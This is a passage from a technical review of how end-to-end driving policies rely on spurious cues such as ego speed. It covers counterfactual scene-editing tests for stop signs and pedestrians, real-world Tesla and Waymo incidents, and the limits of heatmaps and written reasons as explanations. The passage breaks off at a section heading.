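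| DrivoR's input on Bench2Drive | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Success on traffic-sign routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status | 11.6 | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Ego status and memory | 34.7 | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| Ego status and cameras | 61.0 | 30.5% | 40.5% |

When the planner used memory instead of cameras, it ran more red lights and hit more pedestrians. Its 21 successful routes included all five in which another car joins a motorway ahead, because it could handle those by always slowing down at the merge.

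The planners without cameras also had trouble setting off because they often chose a path that stayed in one place. Löwens and colleagues had to make them select paths by predicted progress alone, which raised the driving score from 26.6 to 34.7 with memory and from 0.5 to 11.6 without it. Staying in place resembles the inertia problem, though it may also be reasonable when a planner cannot observe the traffic.

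A longer test does not by itself require a planner to react to traffic. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with runs of up to 56 seconds, the memory-based planner scored 32.2 and the camera-based planner 36.4. The scores were probably close because most routes were simple and straight. RealEngine, another simulator, allows a closer comparison of open-loop and closed-loop testing because the same 14 short scenes were used for both. The memory-based planner scored 87.1 in open loop and 72.3 in closed loop, while the camera-based planner scored 86.6 and 88.2. When the simulator inserted extra road users, the memory-based planner scored 28.1 and the camera-based planner 53.8.

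Training and test drives in these benchmarks overlap in location, so a camera-based planner might also do well by memorising places. Löwens and colleagues checked this by removing all Pittsburgh scenes, about a fifth of the NAVSIM training data, and testing only in Pittsburgh. The ordinary camera-based DrivoR scored 42.7 without the city in its training data and 39.0 with it. When they removed two towns from the Bench2Drive training data, the driving score in those towns was 61.2, compared with 61.0 when the towns were included. Memorised places are therefore unlikely to explain this planner's high scores, although an average over a whole city could hide a few memorised junctions.

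These results don't prove that DrivoR ignores its cameras when it has them, because two planners can earn nearly the same score from different information. Löwens and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the NAVSIM benchmark, where a planner can score highly without reacting to current traffic.

### Separating ego status from the scene

In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that the design of many planners makes the speed cue too easy to use. VAD, an earlier planner, adds ego status when it combines the camera images into a top-down representation of the scene, so ego status reaches the planning stage as part of that representation. Their own planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches, one that builds its scene representation without ego status and one that includes it. A further module combines the branches' decisions into a single path.

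Because the separate scene branch has no information about the car's motion, it produces blurred features for moving objects. Training therefore makes it copy some features from the branch that has ego status, which could reintroduce the speed cue. Tang and colleagues consider the risk minimal because the copying concentrates on areas with other road users.

On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD reduced the average L2 error from VAD's 0.61 metres to 0.47, and the collision rate from 0.28 to 0.12 per cent. The separation into two branches accounts for only part of this improvement. Adding only the two branches to a baseline version lowered the collision rate from 0.22 to 0.15 per cent but raised the error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres. The other components then reduced the error.

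To measure reliance on ego status, Tang and colleagues gave both planners false speeds.

| Speed given to the planner | VAD, L2 error | AdaptiveAD, L2 error | VAD, Bench2Drive score | AdaptiveAD, Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 44.35 | 49.47 |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 41.22 | 45.81 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 22.78 | 29.88 |
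| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 14.63 | 19.91 |
| 100 metres per second | 14.93 m | 5.06 m | 6.14 | 9.42 |

AdaptiveAD did better than VAD in every row, but its normal performance was also better. Relative to that baseline, the improvement was modest. With the speed set to zero, AdaptiveAD's error was 8.7 times its normal value, compared with 9.1 times for VAD. Its error was much less sensitive only at an unrealistic 100 metres per second, where it was 11 times the normal value, compared with 24 times for VAD. On Bench2Drive, AdaptiveAD kept 40 per cent of its normal score at zero speed, and VAD kept 33 per cent.

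The test also cannot distinguish proper from improper use of speed. A car's speed limits where it can be in three seconds, so false speeds should worsen the plans of even a planner that perceives the road perfectly. A better test would keep the speed correct and change the scene.

### Motion cues and annotators' tags

A network that receives one BDD-OIA frame and no speed cannot learn to use the car's current braking as a cue to keep braking. In that respect, tagged images are safer than driving logs. But a single frame doesn't show whether the car has already stopped, and a developer who adds speed and recent motion to show this also reintroduces the motion cue. Erasing the motion from half of the training examples is a compromise, because in those examples the network again has no record of a completed stop.

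If a policy is trained on tags and also receives speed, a test that begins after the human driver has started braking provides little evidence of whether the policy responds to signs. The test needs to start while the car is still cruising.

Motion cues become unreliable in closed-loop driving, because the car's motion then results from the policy's own choices. The position of a stop sign on a side road does not depend on who is driving. A closed-loop test on ordinary streets would therefore probably reveal a policy that never begins to brake, but a policy that brakes for every visible stop sign could pass unless the route includes a junction where the sign applies to other traffic.

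## Tests that change the scene

A recording of a car stopping at a stop sign fits several explanations. The policy may have applied the rule, reacted to the sight of the sign, followed a painted line or continued braking that had already begun. To separate these explanations, a tester can change one thing in the scene, hold the rest fixed and see whether the action changes. An annotator who ticks "traffic sign" is guessing what a driver would have done without the sign, whereas a tester can remove the sign and run the policy again.

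### The two-way test for a stop sign

The test removes the cue from some scenes and adds it to others, without changing what the rule requires. For removal, the tester takes scenes in which a governing sign requires a stop and hides the sign from the camera, perhaps behind a parked lorry. The car must still stop. For addition, the tester takes scenes in which the car may go and adds a stop sign that applies to other drivers, such as those on a slanting side road. The car may still go. Each half has a rate of changed decisions:

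removal rate = scenes where the policy stops with the sign visible but not with it hidden / all scenes where it stops with the sign visible

addition rate = scenes where the policy goes without the sign but stops with it / all scenes where it goes without the sign

Suppose a policy stops in 180 scenes with a governing sign, but drives on in 135 of them when the sign is hidden. Its removal rate is 75 per cent. If it drives on in 190 main-road scenes, but stops in 57 of them when a side-road sign is added, its addition rate is 30 per cent.

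A test that removes a stop sign must leave some other evidence of the duty to stop, such as the word STOP painted on the road, a map entry or earlier frames in which the sign was visible. Without such evidence, the scene shows a junction where nobody has to stop, and driving through is the correct response.

A policy that ignores signs altogether can also produce low rates, so the tester needs a control in which the added sign does govern the car and the policy should stop. The table gives the expected results for four idealised policies, assuming that the removal scenes have a painted stop line and the other scenes do not.

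| Policy | Removal rate | Addition rate | Stops for an added governing sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the whole rule | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Stops for any visible stop sign | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops for painted lines and ignores signs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never stops | Undefined | 0% | 0% |

Some policies also choose their plans partly at random, so the tester should run each unchanged scene more than once. If a policy changes its decision in 5 per cent of identical repeats, an addition rate of 5 per cent is no evidence that the addition affected its decisions.

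### Sign size and a T-shirt

Drivers and passers-by have tried rough versions of this test on public roads. In 2022, Tesla owners complained that the company's Full Self-Driving Beta software stopped too far from some junctions. One owner noticed this on particular motorway exit ramps and measured the stop signs. *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that the signs on the ramps were just over 48 inches tall, while those in the owner's neighbourhood were 30 inches.

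The owner suspected that the software mistook a larger sign for a closer one. This is geometrically plausible, because a sign's height in a camera image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance. A 48-inch sign 40 metres away looks as tall as a 30-inch sign 25 metres away. A model that had learned to judge distance from 30-inch signs would estimate that the larger sign was 25 metres away instead of 40. If the car normally stopped 5 metres from a 30-inch sign, it would stop 8 metres from the 48-inch one.

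In this case the car is right to stop, and the suspected spurious cue affects only where it stops. But exit ramps differ from neighbourhood streets in more than their signs, because cars arrive faster, the road is often wider, and the sign may stand at a different distance from the line. Stumpf notes that other people thought the software positioned the car by timing, regardless of the sign's size. Tesla gave no explanation. A tester could settle the matter by mounting signs of both sizes in turn on the same post and driving up to each repeatedly at the same speed. If the software uses apparent size to estimate distance, the car should stop about 60 per cent farther from the larger sign.

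In the other well-known case, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stepped out from behind parked cars in a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, and a Waymo driverless taxi stopped. Viewers objected that the car might have stopped for a pedestrian entering the road. Carr then stood on the pavement, and according to Mulach, a motoring journalist at CarExpert, taxis stopped in three of four further trials. They drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Results were mixed at night, and the motoring site Carscoops suggests that the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

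Hiding the shirt was a rough removal test, and the result is evidence against the idea that the taxi was stopping for any person near the kerb. But time had also passed by then, and a car may move off once a pedestrian has stood still for a while. There were also only four trials. If they were independent, a result of three in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

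Carr thought the taxi might have misclassified him as a construction worker holding a stop sign. In that case, stopping would be close to the intended behaviour, since drivers have to obey people who direct traffic at roadworks. Varying the person and the sign separately would distinguish the explanations.

| At the kerb | General caution near people | Reaction to any stop sign | Response to a person directing traffic |
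|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a plain shirt | Stop | Go | Go |
| Printed sign on a stand, no person | Go | Stop | Go |
| Person wearing the printed sign | Stop | Stop | Stop |

The published trials cover mainly the bottom row, where all three explanations predict the same action.

### School-bus stop arms

American school buses carry a stop sign on a hinged arm, which the driver extends while children get on or off. Education Week (2026) reports that every state requires cars in both directions to stop for a stopped school bus on a two-lane road without a median. The sign stays on the bus all day, so a driving policy has to take into account whether the sign is extended, as well as whether it is present.

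In autumn 2025, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions.

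In this account, a wrong prediction triggered a conflict between two goals. It includes no claim that a car missed the stop arm or relied on a spurious cue. A learned predictor might have relied on such a cue when it predicted that the bus was waiting for the car, but Waymo did not publish why the new method produced these errors.

In a later incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. This is the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, which had not yet determined a probable cause. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

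The recall may not have fixed the fault. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company finished installing the new software, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The regulator wants to identify the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. So far, the records document the violations but not which features of the scene caused them. A closed-road test could vary the flashing lights, the arm and the bus's movement separately.

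### Removing a pedestrian from the camera image

Researchers can control a scene much more closely by editing recorded images. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested six publicly released policies this way, using pedestrians instead of signs. For each scene they obtained three plans: one from the original image, one with the pedestrian erased and one with the whole image darkened to resemble night. They measured how far two plans lay apart by

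shift = the average distance between the two planned positions, taken every 0.1 seconds for 2.5 seconds

The darkened image is a control. Yang and colleagues reason that lighting should not change where the car goes, so a policy that uses the pedestrian properly should shift a lot when the pedestrian disappears and only a little when the light changes. On average, all six policies shifted more when the light changed than when the pedestrian disappeared.

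The team then looked for genuine avoidance in 246 scenes from Singapore. They counted a response as avoidance if including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance. The real car had been standing still in most of these scenes, so they also tested the policies with the speed input set to 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 combinations of policy, scene and speed, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Only 15 of these, or 1.9 per cent, met the standard for avoidance.

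The artificial speeds may have made the policies look worse than they are. AutoVLA, for example, receives four successive frames from each camera, and frames recorded from a stationary car contradict an artificial speed of 8 metres per second. At the recorded speeds, though, only 53 combinations required a reaction, and the policies took avoiding action in just one.

The team used a separate set of images from Boston and Singapore to compare how far each policy planned to drive with how often its plan hit the pedestrian at 8 metres per second. For the "erased" column, they tested the plan made from the edited image against the pedestrian's recorded path.

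| Policy | Planned distance relative to human driver | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian erased | Pedestrian shift ÷ lighting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 0.47 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 0.25 |
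| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% | 0.23 |

DiffusionDrive seldom hit anyone, but it did almost as well when the pedestrian was hidden from it. It avoided collisions mainly because it planned to drive half as far as a person would, so anyone judging it by collisions alone would wrongly conclude that it was yielding.

Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how far a policy plans to drive and not on what it perceives. The two collision columns differ little, which supports the claim about perception. The link between distance and collisions is weaker, since DiffusionDriveV2 planned to drive further than DiffusionDrive but hit fewer people. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, so its poor results on real images may be partly due to the change of setting.

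One part of the study closely resembles the addition half of the stop-sign test. In scenes where the pedestrian required no reaction, the correct plan is the same with and without the pedestrian. The team scored each policy by

specificity = exp(−shift / 0.5 metres)

A plan that doesn't shift scores 1, and a shift of 0.41 metres scores 0.44, which was SimLingo's score. The others scored between 0.65 and 0.84. A blind policy would also score 1, so the team considers this score alongside the response to pedestrians who do matter. The same method could be used with a side-road stop sign instead of a pedestrian.

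The study also suggests how large a stop-sign test would need to be. Showing that lighting moved a policy's plan more than the pedestrian did took at most 14 frames. Showing that a policy responded to danger at all took an estimated 57 to 1,326 frames for five of the six policies, because few frames required a reaction. The team also made seven predictions from the Boston images before computing any Singapore results. Four held, including the ranking of policies by planned distance, but only 60 per cent of the individual scores stayed within the ranges estimated in Boston. A developer who measured an addition rate in one city should probably not expect the same rate in another.

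### Finding the object that made the car stop

The tests described so far start with a suspected cue. Without one, a tester can remove the objects in a scene one at a time. An older method does this for every vehicle and pedestrian, while *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* removes only the object cited in a model's stated reason.

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a network to predict "go" or "stop" from about a second of video. When it predicted "stop", they masked each tracked object in view, one at a time, and reran the network. They took the object whose removal gave the highest "go" score as the cause of the stop, then compared it with the object that annotators had marked. The two objects matched if their boxes overlapped enough, and the figures below average the accuracy over ten overlap thresholds.

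| Scenario | Test frames | Removal method | Random choice of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 43.0% | 15.1% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 27.0% | 7.1% |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 39.8% | 6.4% |
| Congestion | 99 | 81.0% | 5.5% |

The method beat random choice everywhere and did best in queues, where the cause is usually the large vehicle directly ahead. Its errors are harder to interpret. If removing a cyclist has more effect than removing the pedestrian whom annotators marked, the network may be relying on the wrong object, the mask may have disturbed the image, or the annotators may have misjudged why the driver stopped. The method identifies what influences the network, which may differ from what made the driver stop.

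The recordings also contained stops for signs and red lights, which Li, Chan and Chen left out because they assumed that every cause was a vehicle or a pedestrian. One of the network's failures still occurred at a four-way stop, where it could not predict which car would move first and picked the wrong one. *DROID* (2021) extended the work with a redesigned driver model, still trained only on how drivers responded.

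### Deleting road users who should not matter

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced a public benchmark based on deleting road users from scenes. It uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which represents each road user as an entry in a table of positions and speeds, so deleting one leaves no visual artefacts.

Five people viewed each 20-second scene and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian that affected the Waymo car's driving. The team treated a road user as causal if even one of the five marked it. This cautious rule makes deleting the other road users less likely to change the correct path. A rule requiring two marks would have missed 24 per cent of the causal road users. On average, 13 per cent of the road users in a scene were causal.

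The team tested three families of models that predict the Waymo car's path. Each model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest proposal. They measured how much this error changed in each scene, in either direction, after four kinds of deletion.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
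| As many non-causal as there were causal | 0.051 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |

When equal numbers of road users were deleted, deleting causal ones had almost three times the effect of deleting non-causal ones, so the models were using much of the right information. But deleting all the non-causal road users changed the error nearly as much as deleting all the causal ones. The change from deleting the non-causal ones was 25 to 38 per cent of the original error, depending on the model.

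The change in average error hides most of this effect because improvements in many scenes offset worse predictions in others. Deleting the non-causal road users raised MultiPath++'s average error only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but the average absolute change was 0.141 metres. Similarly, if hiding a stop sign turns 20 stops into "go" and 20 "go" decisions into stops, the total number of stops stays the same even though 40 decisions have changed.

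Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations. The models may infer where the road is from the cars on it, even though they also receive a detailed map. In some examples, the predicted path broke the map's rules after the other cars were deleted. An almost empty scene may also be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change could come from unfamiliarity rather than reliance on a spurious cue. Deleting fewer road users reduces this problem, which may be why the smaller deletion had so much less effect.

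The team released its labels, so other researchers can repeat the test. The labels cover only road users. To extend the test to stop signs, annotators would need to mark which signs govern the car, and researchers could then delete the other signs in the same way.

### Generated images and sets of conflict cases

Image generators let testers add things to real photographs with a written instruction. Gagvani and colleagues used this method to add stop signs to camera scenes. An object detector listed what was in the scene, a vision-language model wrote a suitable instruction, and an image editor carried it out. For example, the instruction would include pedestrians only if the scene had a crosswalk.

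This makes the edits more realistic, but it probably also makes conflict cases harder to produce. A model asked for a plausible stop sign will tend to put it where stop signs usually stand, facing the car. To test the shortcut, the instruction has to specify a sign that faces another road, and someone has to check that the editor drew it at the right angle.

Counterfactual explanation reverses the procedure by starting with a decision and searching for a small edit to the image that would change the decision. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) cites two such methods, STEEX (2022) and OCTET (2023). STEEX uses the meaning of parts of the scene to guide the search, and OCTET takes account of separate objects.

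Suppose a policy brakes at the slanting junction. If the smallest change that makes it drive on is removing the side road's sign, that is good evidence of the shortcut. If the smallest change is to the brake lights of a distant car, the tester has found a cue that nobody suspected. But the result depends on how the program measures the size of a change, and finding one change that works doesn't rule out others.

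The most direct test would be a fixed collection of conflict cases that anyone could run. No public collection devoted to stop signs that govern other traffic appears to exist. The closest is the set of five rebuilt intersections on which Luo and colleagues measured unnecessary braking. Even if these are a fair sample of such intersections, a policy that passes at all five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45 per cent, since a policy with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing five in a row (0.55⁵ = 0.05). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 intersections without a failure.

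Testing a policy on many edited copies of one junction cannot replace testing it on different junctions. The policy may handle that junction's hedge and sign angle correctly in all 300 copies and still fail at another junction.

### Flawed edits and redundant cues

An image editor that removes a sign may leave its post, its shadow or a blurred patch behind. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that generated edits can fail silently by leaving part of the object, changing other road users or the road layout, or adding artefacts. The paper used 400 pairs of images for each of four edits (removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, changing day to night and adding rain), so a few bad edits are easy to miss.

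Yang and colleagues used a separate object detector to check whether their edits had removed the pedestrian. It found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5 per cent of the edited images. They also pasted repaired patches onto empty road. These patches changed the plans 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did, which gives an estimate of how much of the effect came from the editing. For a stop sign, the equivalent control is a blank board of the same size on the same post.

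An edit can also change more than the tester intended, as when Luo and colleagues moved the stop line along with the sign. The detector found only 89.9 per cent of the pedestrians in the darkened images, so darkening sometimes removed the pedestrian as well. When Yang and colleagues used only the edits that had passed the detector's check, the ratio of the pedestrian shift to the lighting shift rose from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.30 and 0.64, but remained below 1 for every policy. Night may also be relevant, since a careful driver may slow down in the dark.

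Redundant cues cause a subtler error. Consider a policy that stops if it detects either a stop sign or a painted line:

| | Line visible | Line hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sign visible | Stop | Stop |
| Sign hidden | Stop | Go |

The policy stops if it sees either the sign or the line, so it still stops when the tester hides only one of them. Each test on its own suggests that the hidden feature doesn't matter, although the two features together determine the action. The tester has to hide each feature separately and also hide both at once.

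Traffic often gives a driver more than one reason to stop. Li, Chan and Chen describe a car that stops behind another vehicle at a red light. Removing the vehicle should not make the car go, because the light is still red. Similarly, when several people are crossing, removing one leaves the others in the way. But their network gave every person in one group a high score as the cause of stopping. They suspected that masking one pedestrian also affected how the network processed the people nearby. When they instead painted each pedestrian out of the image by hand, the scores fell, as they should have.

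The car's recorded motion can also be a redundant cue, even when the tester holds it fixed. If the recording shows a car already braking, the policy may continue the stop after the sign is removed, making the removal rate too low. If it shows a car cruising past a side road, the steady speed may keep the policy from reacting to an added sign, making the addition rate too low. Gagvani and colleagues changed the image, route and recent motion in different combinations and measured the effect on features inside the network. Alone, the image accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation, past motion for 24.0 per cent and the route for 26.1 per cent. Most of the remainder came from combinations of the three. Because these inputs interact, a tester should repeat the stop-sign edit at several speeds.

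### Letting the changed scene play out

Most of these experiments are open-loop, so the comparison is clean because both plans start from the same place, speed and moment. But open-loop tests don't show whether a small change in the plan would grow or fade as the car drove on. Suppose a side-road sign makes each new plan 0.2 metres per second slower than the last, and the policy plans twice a second. After ten seconds, the car has lost 4 metres per second. Or the policy might start to brake 40 metres from the sign, detect the sign's angle at 25 metres and carry on with hardly any loss of speed.

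A closed-loop test distinguishes these outcomes. It also covers the parts of the intended rule that a single plan leaves out, such as whether the car stops before the line, yields, and sets off again while the sign is still in view. The conflict case in which a car has already stopped requires this kind of test, or at least a sequence of frames that includes the stop.

Unlike an edit to a single photograph, an edit to a drive must stay consistent over time. An added sign must grow, turn and pass out of view as a real sign would. A three-dimensional simulator handles these changes, but its images may differ from those of real cameras. Yang and colleagues plan to record real scenes with and without a pedestrian and rebuild them in three dimensions.

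Closed-loop results are harder to attribute to a single cause. Once the car brakes in one version of the scene, the two runs differ in speed, position and view, and the traffic behind may react. If the car then stops, the sign may have started the braking while the low speed kept it going, as in the inertia problem. The comparison still measures the total effect of adding the sign, which is what matters to the driver behind. To find out why the car stopped, the tester can repeat the open-loop test at the moment just before the runs diverge, holding the speed fixed and changing only the sign.

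## What heatmaps and written reasons show

Testing a policy by changing a scene takes at least two runs and a convincing edit. Heatmaps and written reasons are meant to explain a single decision without changing the scene. A heatmap colours the camera image according to how strongly each part influenced the output. A written reason is a sentence the model generates along with its plan, such as "there is a stop sign ahead, so the car should stop". Both are quick, but either can make a decision based on a spurious cue look sound.

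### Making a heatmap

One common kind of heatmap uses gradients. If *S* is the policy's score for "stop" and *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*, then

heat at pixel *i* = |∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*|

A pixel's heat is how fast the score changes when the pixel's brightness changes slightly and everything else stays the same. If raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score from 2.000 to 2.003, the heat is 0.3. A single backward pass through the network, like those used in training, gives the heat of every pixel.

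A gradient describes only how small changes to the image affect the score. If the "stop" score has levelled off because the evidence is already overwhelming, the gradient at the sign can be close to zero, even though removing the sign would reverse the decision. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (Zhu, Wulff and colleagues, 2024) discusses a partial remedy called integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. With an all-black baseline, the method gives no heat to black objects, which is a serious defect on the road because many cars are black.

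The other common kind of heatmap uses attention weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each by a vector, or list of numbers. It then updates each patch's vector by combining information from all the patches:

*yᵢ* = the sum of *aᵢⱼ* × *vⱼ* over all patches *j*

Here *vⱼ* is the vector of information from patch *j*, and the attention weight *aᵢⱼ* is the share given to it. A map of the weights alone can mislead because it leaves out the size of *vⱼ*. Suppose the patch with the stop sign has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while a patch of hedge has a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2. The sign contributes 0.06 and the hedge 0.6, but the map shows the sign as twice as important.

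Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which removing the parts with high attention weights did not consistently harm performance, and others in which the weights did not match gradients. Their method multiplies each weight by the length of its vector, uses gradients to select what matters for a particular action, and averages the result over noisy copies of the image. They tested it on a network that predicts which of four driving actions are possible, and report that it produces clearer maps and ranks important pixels better than earlier attention-based methods.

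### What a bright stop sign establishes

Even a perfect heatmap would not show whether a driving policy relies on a spurious cue. For example, a policy that brakes for any visible stop sign and one that also checks which way the sign faces could both produce heatmaps that highlight the sign.

| Scene | Brakes for any visible sign | Checks which way the sign faces |
|---|---|---|
| Governing sign | Stops, sign bright | Stops, sign bright |
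| Side road's sign | Stops, sign bright | Goes, sign possibly bright |

The sign can be bright in the last case because changing its pixels to make it face the car would raise the "stop" score. The two policies behave differently at the side road, and a tester can see this without a heatmap. Heat on the side road would be slightly more encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the policy had connected the road with the sign.

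Heatmaps are better than written reasons at exposing incidental cues. Nobody expects a billboard to influence braking, so when a heatmap highlights one, the tester has a specific object to remove from the scene.

Early work on driving combined heatmaps with changes to the image. In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA published heatmaps for PilotNet, a small network that steered a car from camera images. The maps highlighted features such as lane markings and other cars. When the researchers shifted the highlighted parts of an image sideways, the steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had much less effect.

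In the same year, Kim and Canny published a steering network that produced attention maps. Zhu and colleagues place this work at the start of a line of research that later added written explanations. Kim and Canny masked each highlighted region in turn and kept only those that affected the steering. A stop sign would pass this filter under either of the two policies in the table.

### Maps that survive random weights

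A heatmap method can also fail to describe the network at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same and resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

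Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of these results may come from the choice of task. If the object to be recognised is also the most prominent thing in the picture, maps for a trained and an untrained network can look alike. Binder and colleagues (2023) objected that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test. A map of pure noise, for example, passes because it changes whenever the weights do. A method that passes may therefore still be untrustworthy, and a failure may be due to the task rather than the method.

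Stop signs are designed to stand out, so a heatmap method that mainly finds sharp edges and strong contrasts will highlight a red octagon with white letters whether or not the policy uses it. A tester can check for this by making the same map for a copy of the policy with random weights. If the sign is just as bright in that map, its brightness in the original is no evidence about what the policy learned.

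### Searching street scenes for misleading patches

A developer with thousands of images cannot inspect a heatmap for each one. In *Patch Shortcuts* (2021), Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues automated the search for spurious cues in a network that decides whether a street scene contains a car. They treated the network as a black box, with access to its answers but not its workings, so they trained a second network, a BagNet, on the same images. A BagNet scores each small patch separately and averages the scores, which shows how much each patch contributed.

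The search then had three steps:

1. Find the patches with the top 1 per cent of scores for "car".
2. Use the dataset's pixel labels to discard patches that really show part of a car.
3. Copy each remaining patch to 198 positions in its own image, one at a time, and check whether the black box now reports a car.

The remaining patches showed things such as bins, kerbs and parts of buildings, mostly from the sides of the road. The black box wrongly detected a car in 10 per cent of the original test images and 20 per cent of the altered copies. A patch from the search caused an error at 20.6 positions on average, and a randomly chosen patch at 11.9. When the researchers scrambled the pixels in a patch or replaced them with their average colour, the figure fell to between 5 and 8. Part of the effect therefore comes from pasting any square into an image, but most depends on what the patch shows.

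The researchers tested a car detector rather than a driving policy, and deliberately chose a simple task. The second step also handles partial cues badly. In a search for shortcuts to "stop", the program would use the pixel labels to classify a stop sign as a proper reason, and would discard the patch that mattered most.

A BagNet could still help to check whether a task requires a network to relate distant parts of a scene. The BagNet here classified 96.95 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 97.48 per cent for the black box, so its task hardly required that. A developer could run the same check by training a BagNet on "stop" and "go" labels. If it matched the full policy, the test set would contain too few cases in which a policy has to relate a sign to a road elsewhere in the image.

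### Reasons written before the plan

Some newer driving policies build on vision-language models, which take in images and text and generate text. Developers train these policies to write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an action or a planned path. This is appealing for stop signs because written reasoning can include details that a heatmap cannot show, such as that the sign faces the side road.

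A driving system's written reason is informative about its decision only if the planned path depends on that reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that some produce the text and the path from the same visual features, with no explicit link between them. The text may then be a justification for a decision the system reached another way.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's plans depend on its written reasons in *More Than Meets the Eye?*. They built DriveMind, a dataset of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. Each example contains camera images and text, called textual priors, giving the car's speed, past path and navigation target. The model learns to write an analysis of the scene and then a path for the next three seconds.

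Another model, GPT-4.1, wrote the reasons in the training data. It was given the path the human driver actually took and told to explain it as if predicting it. Its reasons are therefore rationalisations, like those of the BDD-X workers. It was also told to identify visible traffic signs and explain whether they affected the car, so the format can record whether a visible sign applies to the car. Human reviewers checked about 5,000 examples and sent back only two.

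Song and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model with different inputs, then tested them on 200 scenes of each of 14 types.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, textual priors and written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and textual priors, no reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Textual priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasons, no textual priors | 54.56 | 79.19 |

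Removing the reasons, or both the reasons and the images, made almost no difference, but removing the textual priors made performance much worse. The result was similar with a second vision-language model, and the model without images matched the full one even in difficult scenes such as turns and lane changes. This repeats the earlier finding about ego status in planners without language. The reasons may have so little effect because speed and past path already predict the next three seconds well, so training gains little by making the plan depend on the reasons.

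The researchers then interfered with the full version while it was running. When they gave it images from a contradictory scene, it scored 92.36 in open loop and 92.27 in closed loop. When they inserted a driving decision from an incompatible scene into its reasoning, it scored 92.39 and 92.17.

These two tests rule out a strong influence of the text on the plans, but they could miss a weaker one. The open-loop score counts a three-second plan as a miss only if some point is more than 6 metres from the recorded path. A car that braked from 8 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared would be 9 metres short after three seconds, so following a false instruction to brake would usually lower the score, but a shift of one or two metres would not. Comparing each plan with the one made before the swap would be more sensitive.

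The scores also provide little evidence about whether a policy obeys stopping rules. About 1,600 training examples come from scene types that are named after stop signs, but none of the 14 test types is. The closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort, with no term for obeying a stop sign or a red light.

### The Causal Probe

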